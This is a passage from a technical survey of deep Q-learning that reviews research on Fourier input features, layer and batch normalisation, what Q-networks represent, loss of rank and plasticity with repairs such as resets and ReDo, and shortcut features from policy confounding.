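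In Q-learning, the optimal action values can be jagged even when the rewards and transitions are simple. In *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*, Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) studied a problem whose state is a number between 0 and 1 and whose reward is the state itself. Each of the two actions moves the agent according to a zigzag function with ten kinks. The value of a state depends on where the agent will be many steps later, so computing it means applying these functions repeatedly. Applying a function with ten straight pieces twice can give up to 100 pieces, and three times up to 1,000. As Yang and colleagues raised the discount factor γ from 0.1 to 0.99, more of Q* lay in high frequencies.

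A four-layer network with 400 units per layer, trained on Q-learning targets for 400 epochs (passes through all the data), badly underfitted Q*, producing a curve that was far too smooth. It still underfitted when the targets were the true values of Q*, so bootstrapping alone could not explain the underfitting. A 12-layer network also underfitted the true values. The original four-layer network fitted them well after 2,000 epochs, which shows that it could represent Q* but needed more training. A Q-learning agent seldom gets that much training on one set of targets.

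Changing the input to Fourier features let the four-layer network fit Q* perfectly within 400 epochs, without a target network. Fourier features replace the raw input x with many waves of the form sin(w·x + b), where w and b start out random. States 0.50 and 0.51 are almost the same number, but the feature sin(40πx) is 0 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so the network can easily give them different values. A bandwidth setting controls the typical size of w, and a larger bandwidth makes the kernel more local.

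Yang and colleagues also found these benefits on eight simulated robot tasks, where they used Fourier features in an algorithm that trains a Q-network alongside a policy network. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run, the agent with Fourier features matched the ordinary network's score with a sixth of the updates. Using the features only in the Q-network worked as well as using them in both networks, while using them only in the policy network did not help.

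When trained without a target network, the ordinary network failed on all eight tasks. The network with Fourier features did as well as it had with a target network on two tasks, did worse but still learned on three, and failed on the other three. Fourier features therefore stabilise training, but not fully, and the paper's main text overstates the effect when it reports only minor losses on seven tasks.

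### The cost of a local encoding

An encoding that removes all interference also removes all generalisation. With a one-hot input for 1,000 states, the agent has to visit each state to learn anything about it. Tile coding is a compromise, because an update to one state also changes the values of states that share tiles with it. If a linear learner uses eight grids, an update to one state changes the value of another by half as much when they share four tiles, and not at all when they share none.

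A grid over all dimensions also grows too quickly to be practical. With four tiles per dimension, it has 256 tiles for Acrobot's four dimensions, about a million for ten, and far more than any computer could store for the 78 inputs of the four-legged robot. If each dimension is binned separately, the number of bins grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A linear learner with separate bins can only add a function of the position to a function of the velocity, so it cannot learn that a state is good only when the two have the same sign. A network can learn this by combining the bins in its hidden layers. Ghiassian, Rafiee and colleagues tested at most four dimensions and left open how well their encodings work with many more.

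The best bandwidth for Fourier features varied by a factor of 30 across Yang and colleagues' eight tasks. It was three times as high for walking as for running with the same four-legged robot, so it depends on the value function and not just on the inputs. Using fewer than about 40 features per input number hurt performance.

An encoding that is too detailed can hurt learning. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) feeds a deep Q-network Chebyshev polynomials of its inputs, of the form cos(n · arccos x), which oscillate faster as the degree n increases. On CartPole, a simple balancing task, polynomials up to degree 4 did very well, but performance collapsed with polynomials up to degree 8. On Acrobot, the agent needed degree 8 to find its best policy. *Beyond ReLU* attributes the collapse to Q-learning's noisy targets, because a very flexible encoding fits the noise and bootstrapping then amplifies it.

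This contrasts with the view of Yang and colleagues, who think the main problem is that networks underfit real detail. In 2021, Li and Pathak had also recommended Fourier features, but for smoothing out noise. The two views are compatible if the effect depends on the bandwidth, since a low bandwidth smooths the learned values and a high one sharpens them. This work has not produced a reliable rule for choosing the bandwidth in advance, so users have to tune it for each task.

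### Normalisation inside the network

**Layer normalisation** keeps the activations in later layers on a steady scale, which scaling the inputs alone does not do. For each input, it subtracts the mean of a layer's activations and divides by their standard deviation. Activations of (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become (−1.22, 0, 1.22), so multiplying all the layer's weights by ten does not change the normalised activations. *Priors Matter* (2025) lists this property among the advantages of layer normalisation for deep Q-learning. *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) uses a version without adjustable constants in a Q-network that learns from a stream of experience.

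Layer normalisation can also erase information, as it would in the two-state example, where the states differ only in the size of their one feature. Constant terms in the layer prevent this.

**Batch normalisation** rescales each unit by its mean and standard deviation, taken either from the current batch of inputs or, usually after training, from a stored running average. In control tasks with continuous actions, CrossQ used it in place of a target network and learned from much less experience than its predecessor, according to *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025). Earlier studies on Atari had found that batch normalisation made deep Q-learning worse.

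Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the source of the statistics explains much of this failure. They used C51, the distributional learner with 51 fixed returns, on 26 Atari games, and changed only how the target network normalised its activations. The scores below are areas under the learning curve, relative to C51 without normalisation:

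| Statistics in the target network | Score |
|---|---|
| Stored running average | 48% |
| Current batch | 154% |

The stored activation averages come from states the agent met earlier, and were computed with older weights. When the agent's behaviour changes, they no longer fit the activations they rescale, much as outdated input statistics give a familiar state a new encoding. Making the averages follow recent batches more closely steadily raised the score towards that of the version that uses the current batch.

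The same change also worked for PQN, an algorithm by Gallici and colleagues that has no replay buffer or target network. With stored statistics everywhere, PQN played Pong no better than a random player. Using statistics from the current batch only for the targets left its score near the minimum at the original settings. Using them only to choose actions raised the final score to 18.4, and using them for both gave 20.5 out of a possible 21. PQN can do this because it plays many copies of the game at once, so it always has a batch of states available. The drawback is that a state's action values now depend on which other states are in the batch.

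PQN with batch normalisation reached a final interquartile mean of 4.59 over 400 million frames on the 26 games, compared with 4.14 with layer normalisation. When Palenicek and colleagues replaced the squared error with a classification loss, both versions finished at about 4.67. They conclude that batch normalisation is workable for such agents, but not that it is generally better than layer normalisation.

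## What a deep Q-network comes to represent

The input encoding affects which situations a deep Q-network represents similarly at the start of training. Training changes these similarities until the last hidden layer gives some situations similar features, and so similar action values, and gives others different features.

### Maps of the last hidden layer

Early attempts to see how a deep Q-network arranges game situations used t-SNE, which places points with many coordinates on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. The 2015 DQN paper included such a map of the network's last hidden layer. In *Graying the black box* (2016), Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor mapped 120,000 situations for each of three games and coloured the points by quantities such as the estimated value or the position of the ball.

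In Breakout, a good strategy is to dig a tunnel through one side of the brick wall so that the ball bounces around above it. Three clusters on the map contained the situations in which the agent was digging, and the agent left them only once the tunnel was open. Another cluster came from a bug in the game that lets the ball slip through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these situations high values, as it did when the tunnel was open. Zahavy and colleagues concluded that the network groups situations by the game's dynamics as well as by how the screen looks.

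In Seaquest, where a submarine collects divers and must surface for oxygen, the map separated situations with and without a diver on board, but the estimated values were no higher with one. The large bonus requires six divers and the agent never collected more than two, so the network had not learned that collecting divers leads to the bonus.

A person has to interpret the clusters in these maps. The maps also include no network trained in another way for comparison, so a reader cannot separate the effect of Q-learning from that of the images.

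### Mirror-image states

To judge a grouping, one needs to know which situations the task makes equivalent. Bisimulation, the strictest condition for merging states, misses symmetries in which the actions change along with the states. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, illustrate this with a grid of two by two cells. Suppose the agent starts at the bottom left, entering the top-right cell pays 1 and ends the episode, moving into a wall has no effect, and γ is 0.9. The optimal action values are:

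| Cell | Up | Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Bottom right | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |
| Top left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Reflecting the grid in the diagonal from start to goal swaps the bottom-right and top-left cells. If the reflection also swaps up with right and down with left, the bottom two rows of the table match. Bisimulation cannot merge these cells, because going up gives a reward of 1 from the bottom-right cell and 0 from the top-left. Grouping cells that share a best action puts the bottom-right cell with the start, since up is optimal in both, although their best values differ.

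An **MDP homomorphism** captures the mirror symmetry. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, extended earlier methods for shrinking decision processes to cover such cases. A homomorphism has a function f that assigns each state to a group and, for each state s, a function g_s that relabels the actions available there. Two conditions must hold for every state and action:

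- The reward r(s, a) equals the reward of the relabelled action g_s(a) in the group f(s).
- The probability of moving from s to any state in a group equals the probability that the relabelled action leads to that group in the smaller process.

If the relabelling leaves every action unchanged, this is bisimulation. State-action pairs that map to the same pair in the smaller process have the same optimal value, as *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) notes, so the grid's table shrinks from 12 entries to 6. An optimal policy for the smaller process is also optimal in the original once the agent translates "towards the goal" back into "up" or "right".

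In Ravindran and Barto's *Relativized Options* (2003), an agent had to fetch objects from five rooms that were rotated or reflected copies of one another. It learned a single policy for fetching an object and leaving, and worked out from its own moves which of eight rotations and reflections applied in each room. In one room, it had identified the correct transformation by the tenth step.

A DQN cannot give mirrored cells identical features and still choose the best action in both, because that action is "up" in one and "right" in the other. But each action's value differs by at most 0.1 between the two cells, and all the values are between 0.81 and 1, so nearly identical features can produce nearly correct values.

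### One maze, two learning methods

Halvagal and colleagues tested whether networks discover such equivalences without being told about them. They compared DQN with PPO, which learns state values only to reduce noise in its policy updates. Both agents learned to find the goal in a maze modelled on a labyrinth for mice, with six two-way choices on the route. Both agents received an overhead image of the maze and used the same network architecture up to the output layers.

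**Representational similarity analysis**, a method from neuroscience, measures which states a network treats alike:

1. Record a layer's activations for every state in the maze.
2. Subtract the average over all states.
3. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of states, which is 1 if their activations point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.
4. Compare the average similarity of a chosen kind of pair, such as mirror images, with the average over all pairs.

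In the trained DQN, states that are equivalent under the homomorphism had similar representations, while states that only share a best action did not. PPO showed the opposite pattern. Both networks solved the maze, so a failure to learn the task does not explain the difference. Halvagal and colleagues attribute it to the learning objective, since DQN has to represent values, which equivalent states share, while PPO mainly has to represent which action to take.

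The two groupings overlap, which could confuse the comparison. Only 2.4% of all pairs of states are structurally equivalent, but 62% of those pairs share a best action, compared with 30% of all pairs. A network that grouped states purely by action, giving pairs with the same best action a similarity of 1 and all others 0, would average 0.62 on equivalent pairs and 0.30 overall, so it would appear to have learned some of the structure. PPO showed almost no such effect, so the overlap does not explain the contrast.

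The overlap also explains little of DQN's slight same-action similarity, although Halvagal and colleagues cite it as the reason. A network that grouped states purely by structure would average only 0.05 on same-action pairs.

DQN and PPO also differ in their training data, since DQN replays old experience and PPO is on-policy. As a control, Halvagal and colleagues trained a deep version of SARSA, which is on-policy like PPO but learns action values like DQN. They used a smaller maze with four levels of choices, random starting positions and extra rewards for getting closer to the goal, and they retrained DQN and PPO on it for comparison. SARSA grouped states by structure, as DQN did, so replay is an unlikely cause of this grouping.

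It is less clear whether DQN has learned the structure or only the values. Structurally equivalent states are equally far from the goal, so their best action values are equal, and Halvagal and colleagues say that in this maze a good encoding of the values coincides with the homomorphism. Comparing states that have equal values but are not structurally equivalent would help show which it has learned.

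Results from other tasks support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Halvagal and colleagues compared situations in CartPole and Pong with their mirror images. Only DQN gave these pairs more similar features than random pairs, and in Pong the difference was small. In CartPole, both networks gave similar features to situations in which they chose the same action.

Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar split within a single agent. PPO's actor chooses actions and its critic estimates values, often from shared features. Garcin and colleagues gave each its own network and trained the agent on Procgen, a set of games with many generated levels. These are the changes compared with shared features:

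| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which action led from one situation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two situations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |
| Value of the situation | +37% | +41% |
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |

The actor and critic learn from the same games, so these differences support the idea that the objective shapes the features. But the actor's features also gained information about values, so the split between values in the critic and actions in the actor is not clean.

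### Reusing features in another task

If DQN's features reflect the structure of a task, they might be more useful in a new task with similar structure. Halvagal and colleagues trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps, replaced the output layer, and trained them on another game. The table shows average scores over three runs at the end of the second stage, first without and then with the earlier training.

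| New game | Earlier game | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Pong | 4.15 → 4.90 | 5.13 → 4.73 |
| Breakout | Space Invaders | 4.15 → 5.45 | 5.13 → 5.06 |
| Pong | Breakout | 11.78 → 12.69 | 2.12 → −1.67 |
| Pong | Space Invaders | 11.78 → 5.89 | 2.12 → −2.05 |
| Space Invaders | Breakout | 19.27 → 19.29 | 15.72 → 15.17 |
| Space Invaders | Pong | 19.27 → 20.17 | 15.72 → 16.82 |

DQN did better than PPO overall, but only its gain from moving from Space Invaders to Breakout was larger than the spread between results, and its largest change was a loss. Halvagal and colleagues attribute that loss to a difference in symmetry, since Space Invaders and Breakout have a left-right symmetry and Pong has a top-bottom one. But Breakout and Pong differ in the same way, and DQN improved slightly when it moved between them in either direction. When the agents trained on the first game for 200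 million steps instead of 10 million, the benefit mostly disappeared or turned negative.

Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, studied transfer on a larger scale, in a maze of 15 by 15 cells. They trained deep Q-networks to reach one goal, some with an extra prediction task, and froze the features. They then trained a new value network on each of the 150 sets of features for each of 173 goal positions, which gave 25,950 combinations. They measured six properties of the features. One was how little interference the updates cause, and the table lists the other five, with their levels in the features that transferred best.

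| Property | What it measures | Best features |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity reduction | How gently values change as the features change | High |
| Dynamics awareness | How much closer a state is to its successor than to a random state | Medium to high |
| Diversity | Whether states with similar values still have distinct features | Medium to high |
| Orthogonality | How close to perpendicular the features of different states are | Medium |
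| Sparsity | The share of features that are zero | Medium |

The features that transferred best did not have extreme scores on any property. The scores also did not determine how well features transferred, since features from ordinary networks with similar scores could transfer very differently.

The type of hidden unit affected transfer more than any of the extra prediction tasks did. Ordinary units transferred very well to goals similar to the original one but often did worse than learning from scratch on less similar goals. Units that sort each number into one of 20 bins, so that most features are zero, transferred more consistently. None of the features helped when the new value network was linear.

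Features that group states by the structure of one task can slow learning when the task changes. In the two-by-two grid, moving the goal to the top left breaks the mirror symmetry, and the two cells that were equivalent now need very different values, which are harder to learn if the features have merged the cells too closely. Features specialised in this way score lower on the diversity measure.

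Transfer between games also varies for reasons that have little to do with the features. Tyo and Lipton (2020), in *How Transferable Are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, copied the first two or four of a Rainbow agent's five layers into a new network, then either froze them or kept training them. In 111 trials on three Atari games, the copied layers made little difference in Berzerk, helped in Krull and usually hurt in River Raid. Features that helped when transferred from one game to another did not necessarily help in the opposite direction.

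In River Raid, the agent failed even with four frozen layers from a network that had already learned the game. The original network played well with those layers, so the failure must come from relearning the last layer. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that the features are poor. Transfer generally worked better when the copied layers could keep learning.

Training on similar-looking games does not always help either. *Pretraining Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared training on frames from a group of similar Atari games with training on frames from the target game alone. Training on the group raised the score modestly in Kangaroo and lowered it in most other games.

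### What similarity leaves open

Two networks can compute identical values and still differ in how similarly they represent the same states. Suppose four states have the features (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the value is the sum of the two features. The cosine similarity of the first two states is 0. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves all four values unchanged but raises that similarity to 0.98.

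Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied how much the features of two-layer linear networks can vary while the networks still solve the same task. They found a network that solved its task perfectly while its features for the different items formed the outline of an elephant. The task determines the pattern of similarities between items' features only for some solutions, such as those with the smallest possible weights. Requiring a network to tolerate noise in its weights also fixes this pattern, but requiring it to tolerate noisy inputs or perform well on new data does not. A similarity pattern may therefore reflect which of several equivalent solutions training reached, as well as what the network has to compute.

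Symmetric inputs cause a related problem. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) considers four units that respond to directions on a circle. Rotating all the units' preferred directions together can change the similarity between their responses to two perpendicular directions from 0 to 0.5, without affecting how accurately a linear readout can recover the direction.

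Similarity analysis can also miss information that a network uses. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned to detect one easy and one hard property of its input. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variation in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, so similarity analysis mostly picked up the easy one. In a DQN, a state's value may be like the easy property, and the small differences between actions like the hard one. Low similarity between states with the same best action does not mean that the features lack information about these differences, since the DQN uses the features to choose its actions.

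Halvagal and colleagues describe their transfer results as a correlation. To test whether the grouping itself helps, they suggest, as future work, training PPO with an added loss that pulls equivalent states together and checking whether it transfers better.

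## Loss of representational capacity during training

A deep Q-network's features can get worse as training goes on. The network may give increasingly similar features to situations that need different values, or it may become slower to learn any new values. This happens mainly because the network trains on targets computed from its own estimates. These targets change whenever the estimates improve or the agent finds a new reward, so one set of weights has to fit a long series of different targets.

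### Effective rank, dormant units and plasticity

**Effective rank** counts the independent directions in which the learned features are more than negligibly large. The features for a batch of situations form a matrix with one row per situation, and its singular values measure how large the features are along a set of perpendicular directions. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) defines effective rank as the smallest number of singular values that make up at least 99% of the sum of all of them. If the singular values are 10, 5, 1 and 0.05, the sum is 16.05. The largest two make up 93.5% of it and the largest three 99.7%, so the effective rank is 3.

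*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and Dabney, 2022) counts the singular values above a fixed threshold, which also detects features that shrink towards zero. In the example, dividing every feature by 10,000 leaves the 99% count at 3 but reduces the number of singular values above 0.01 from four to zero. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) uses a third measure, based on the entropy of the singular values, which gives 2.3 for the same example.

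A **dormant unit** is one that hardly responds to any input. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit by dividing its average absolute activation by the average for its layer. If four units in a layer have average activations of 4, 3, 1 and 0, their scores are 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold such as 0.1, so only the last of these four is dormant.

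**Loss of plasticity**, which Lyle and colleagues call capacity loss, is a decline during training in a network's ability to learn new targets. They measure it by taking a network from some point in training, giving it a new function to fit, and recording the error after a fixed number of training steps. Underfitting from the start is a separate problem, which networks with raw inputs had even on the true Q* values.

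A network can have any one of these problems without the others. Suppose a layer has two units, with features (1, 1) in room 1 of the two-room example and (2, 2) in room 2. Both units are active, but the effective rank is 1. Without a constant term, the last layer can therefore do no better than the learner whose only input was the room number. Now suppose a layer has four units, with features (1, 0, 0, 0) in room 1 and (0, 1, 0, 0) in room 2. Half of its units are dormant, but the output weights can still give the two rooms any values.

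Lyle and colleagues give the example of two networks that output zero for every input. One has output weights of zero and can learn new values immediately. The other can barely learn because all its hidden units are stuck at zero, and such units receive no gradient.

### How bootstrapping lowers the rank

Kumar and colleagues trained DQN on fixed records of Atari play. After an initial period of learning, the effective rank of the network's learned features fell until only 20 to 100 of the 512 possible directions were active, and scores generally fell with it. Neither a dataset four times as large nor conservative Q-learning prevented this. When the agent kept playing while it trained, making more gradient updates per step caused the rank to fall sooner and lowered the scores.

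Several control experiments suggest that bootstrapping causes the collapse. In a small grid world, the rank stayed high when the network trained directly on the true Q* values. It fell when the network learned the values of a fixed policy, so the collapse does not require the maximum in the Q-learning target. The rank also fell when the researchers restarted the network from random weights before each round of fitting, but not when the targets were complete observed returns. As the rank dropped in the grid world, the best weighted sum of the features fitted Q* increasingly poorly.

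A simplified version of their analysis shows how the loss of capacity builds up. Suppose each round of fitting captures 99% of a strong pattern in the targets but only 50% of a weak one, because training stops early. Every state leads back to itself, both patterns have a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9, so both have a true value of 10. Training directly on the true values would give 9.9 for the strong pattern and 5 for the weak one. With bootstrapping, each target includes the shortfall from the previous round, and the values settle at 9.08 and 0.91. The weak pattern is then a tenth the size of the strong one instead of half. Features that represent such weak patterns contribute little to the singular values, so the effective rank falls.

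### Fitting one target after another

Lyle and colleagues tested whether changing targets alone can damage a network. They trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits to reproduce the outputs of a randomly initialised network, then switched to another such network, 30 times in all, with the same training budget each time. Error on later targets grew, most of all in small networks, but networks with about a million weights got better at learning new targets.

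They then took DQN, Rainbow and a distributional agent from different points in their Atari training and trained each to fit random functions for 50,000 steps. In most games, agents from later in training fit these functions modestly worse. The effective rank fell consistently only in games with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. When rewards almost never occur, a network that outputs zero everywhere already fits its targets, so little in the training keeps its features distinct.

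Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant units depends on the targets in the same way. In an image-classification task, the number fell during training when the labels were fixed, but jumped each time they shuffled the labels. In DQN it rose steadily, even when the agent learned from a fixed dataset. When both the dataset and the targets were fixed, it fell, so the moving targets matter more than the changing data.

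Dormant units generally stayed dormant, and removing them did not affect the agent's performance. Dormancy does harm later learning. When Sokar and colleagues trained a network with many dormant units to imitate a good agent, its performance got worse, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. Doubling or quadrupling the width left the share of dormant units about the same, so the benefit of size in the digit experiment does not carry over directly to DQN.

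### Primacy bias

An agent that trains heavily on its first experiences can fail to learn from later ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this tendency primacy bias. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions that trains an action-value network alongside a policy network. On a task where a four-legged robot must run, they collected 100 steps of experience, made 100,000 updates on them, and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

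In a second experiment, an agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. An agent with fresh weights learned quickly when given the first agent's replay buffer. The first agent had collected useful data but could no longer learn from it.

Nikishin and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, but Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, found a different explanation. They repeated the first experiment on an easier task, with 1,000 steps of data and up to 100,000 updates. The action values became enormous even for actions in the data, whose values an overfitted network would get right. The agents eventually learned, but more slowly after longer initial training.

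Hussing and colleagues suspect that the growth in action values starts with overvalued untried actions, as in offline learning, and that momentum in the Adam optimiser amplifies it. Keeping the policy close to the recorded actions reduced the growth but did not eliminate it. In some runs, the values then crashed from very high to very low and the effective rank dropped with them, so low rank in this setting may be a consequence of diverging values. Some of these runs recovered and others did not.

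### Whether low rank causes failure

Lyle and colleagues compared Rainbow's rank and score in the games where it stays below human level. Agents with low rank scored less than half the human average, and those with high rank tended to do better. One run on a version of Pong with rare rewards began to learn only after its rank had recovered. They concluded that a sufficiently high rank appears necessary for progress but is not enough by itself.

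Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, found that even the correlation between rank and score depends on the choice of experiments. With one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates, higher rank went with higher scores. When they added more models and a much wider range of settings, the correlation disappeared and almost reversed. Some changes, such as a different activation function or an extra training loss, raised the rank without improving play. The rank also fell to a low value early in training, while the network was learning simple behaviours, and the high scores came later, so low rank at that stage is not a sign of failure. An underfitting phase sometimes followed, in which rank and score can fall together.

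Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, separated low rank from growing values in 612 runs of SAC and a related algorithm on five simulated bodies. Their critics had two layers of 2,048 units without normalisation, and most agents made 2 to 16 updates per step. An automatic check stopped any run whose loss or average action value exploded.

In HalfCheetah, a running task, more than three quarters of the critic's units went dormant. At 16 updates per step, the effective rank by the entropy measure fell from about 415 to 120 as learning began. The agent's return still kept rising for 60,000 steps, and its action values stayed in the hundreds. At the same setting in Walker2d, a walking task, the values grew until the guard had stopped all ten runs.

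At four updates per step, the guard stopped 31 of 64 Walker2d runs within 80,000 steps, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. Bu and colleagues tested which measurements at step 15,000 predicted whether the guard would stop a run. For each measurement, the table gives the probability that it ranks a run the guard later stopped above one it did not. Random guessing would score 0.5, but their testing method gives useless measurements somewhat lower scores.

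| Measurement at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant, a four-legged walker |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of action values since step 5,000 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Fall in effective rank since learning began | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of dormant units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Dormant units did not predict divergence, but the fall in rank after learning began predicted it about as well as growing values did, and rank began to fall at about the same time as values began to grow. The HalfCheetah agent survived a large fall in rank at the very start of learning, after which its rank stayed at 73% or more of its later peak. The experiments show that an agent can survive dormant units and an early loss of rank, but not that it can survive a later collapse in rank.

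Growing action values did not always lead to divergence. Four Ant runs reached 200,000 steps without being stopped by the guard. Their average action values peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold, although three were rising again at the end. Nobody knows whether the stopped runs would have recovered. Critic size and batch size also matter, since none of 24 Walker2d runs with standard 256-unit layers and smaller batches diverged within 40,000 steps, even at 16 updates per step.

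A critic that is still learning may learn less than a newly initialized one. In HalfCheetah, restarting the critic at intervals gave a higher return at 60,000 steps in all six paired comparisons, even though no run had diverged.

Lost plasticity may also show up in the curvature of the loss function, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move, rather than in the features. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for PPO, as the randomness of the policy shrinks to zero, the effective rank of this curvature falls to at most the number of action dimensions times the batch size. This result is about a policy network and has no direct counterpart for a Q-network's features.

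### Resets and recycled units

A **reset** replaces some or all of an agent's weights with new random ones and keeps the replay buffer. Performance drops at first but soon recovers as the agent trains on the stored experience. Emptying the buffer as well badly hurts performance, so resets are hard to use when an agent has too much experience to store. Nikishin and colleagues found that the best number of layers to reset depends on the task. On Atari, resetting only the last layer worked best, probably because the earlier layers hold features that take a long time to learn.

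Kumar and colleagues found that restarting the network did not prevent the loss of rank, but each new network in their experiment had to fit targets computed by the old one. Nikishin and colleagues restarted the target networks too, in the agents that had them, so their results with resets need not conflict with this finding.

Sokar and colleagues' method, ReDo, resets only dormant units, giving them new random incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero. If a unit's output was always zero, resetting it does not change the network's output, but the unit can learn again. Performance collapsed when random units or the most active ones were reset instead.

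### Penalties and normalisation

Other repairs act on the features throughout training. Kumar and colleagues add a penalty equal to the square of the feature matrix's largest singular value minus the square of its smallest, which pushes the features to spread more evenly over all directions. The penalty helped most on fixed datasets. They say it treats a symptom rather than the root cause, and its mixed results in online play support that.

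Lyle and colleagues' method, InFeR, adds ten extra outputs to the network and trains them to match a multiple of their initial values. This preserves some of the variety in the initial features. Adding the features of a fixed random network did not help, so the benefit comes from the penalty restraining all the layers. In games where InFeR hurt performance, doubling the width of the last hidden layer reduced or removed the drop in performance.

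**Decorrelation** penalises features for rising and falling together. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (Mavrin, Yao and Kong, 2019) adds the average squared covariance over all pairs of features in a batch to DQN's loss. The covariance of two features is zero if they vary independently. In Bowling, two of three plain DQN runs scored below a random player although their features had almost no covariance, so the penalty had nothing to correct. Covariance is also near zero when features hardly vary, so it cannot distinguish such features from useful independent ones.

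Normalisation is meant to limit the growth of the action values. Hussing and colleagues divide the critic's feature vector by its length, so the last layer sets the scale of the values. After 100,000 updates on the first data, this critic's values were the right size and the agent started learning at once. Bu and colleagues used layer normalisation, which stopped the divergence in Walker2d but lowered the return.

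The experiments below used different agents, tasks and amounts of data, so the sizes of the effects are not comparable between rows.

| Repair | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Resets (Nikishin and colleagues) | Interquartile mean on Atari-100K up from 0.38 to 0.48 of the human score; on control tasks, up from 501 to 656 for SAC |
| ReDo (Sokar and colleagues) | Better than resets or a penalty on large weights on 17 Atari games, at one update per step |
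| Singular-value penalty (Kumar and colleagues) | On fixed data, DQN better in all 16 games, by a median of 74.5%; in online play, Rainbow up 20.6% and DQN down 11.5% |
| InFeR (Lyle and colleagues) | Better than Rainbow overall on 57 games, with the largest gains where Rainbow is far below human level; slower learning in some games, such as Asteroids |
| Decorrelation (Mavrin and colleagues) | DQN's median score on 49 games up from 50% to 70% of the human score after 20 million frames |
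| Unit-length features (Hussing and colleagues) | With 8 updates per step, about as good as resets with 32, on 15 control tasks |
| Layer normalisation (Bu and colleagues) | 0 of 32 Walker2d runs diverged, against 17 of 32 without it; about a third of the return in the pairs where neither run diverged |

Sparse features, most of which are zero for any given input, are another possible repair. They are easy to confuse with dormant units, which have low average activity compared with the rest of their layer. With a one-hot vector for 100 equally common states, each feature is zero 99% of the time, but none is dormant, because all are equally active on average. The 100 singular values are equal, so the effective rank by the 99% rule is 99. Tile-coded and binned inputs are sparse, but the experiments on Mountain Car and Acrobot don't show whether sparse features also prevent a loss of rank or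 plasticity over long training.

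## Values that rest on the wrong features

A network can keep a high effective rank, have no dormant units and fit its targets closely, yet base its action values on the wrong part of the input. This can happen when two features always occur together in the agent's experience. Both then predict the return equally well, so the training error is the same whichever one the network uses.

Suppose a learner has to estimate a value that equals the height b of a ball. Its input also includes the height e of an opponent's paddle, which is always level with the ball in the training data. The estimate is w₁·b + w₂·e, and both weights start at zero. Since b and e are equal, every gradient step changes both weights by the same amount, and they end at 0.5 each. This fits the training data perfectly, but if the paddle stops at height 0 while the ball is at 10, the estimate is 5 instead of 10. If the paddle's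 input has twice the scale of the ball's, the weights end at 0.2 for the ball and 0.4 for the paddle, and the estimate is only 2. A feature like the paddle's height, which predicts well in training but does not determine the outcome, is called a **shortcut**.

### Correlations from the agent's own habits

An agent can create shortcuts by its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this **policy confounding**. Their main example, the Frozen T-Maze, is a version of the T-maze in which the agent can see its location. The sign at the start is a green or purple signal that stands for the goal of the same colour. The right goal pays 1, the wrong one pays −1, and every step costs 0.1. The agent's input includes a stack of past observations, so the signal is still available later. The habit forms in stages:

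1. At first the agent moves at random. Its location reveals nothing about the signal, so it needs both to predict the reward.
2. It learns to go up after a green signal and down after a purple one, and then straight on to the goal.
3. From then on, it is on the upper path only when the signal was green. Location alone now predicts the reward, so the network can drop the signal without any increase in error.
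4. In the test version, ice in the middle of the maze pushes the agent from one path to the other. Its location now points to the wrong goal.

The formal definition concerns a representation Φ that keeps only some of the variables describing the state. A policy π confounds Φ if, for some state s and action a,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

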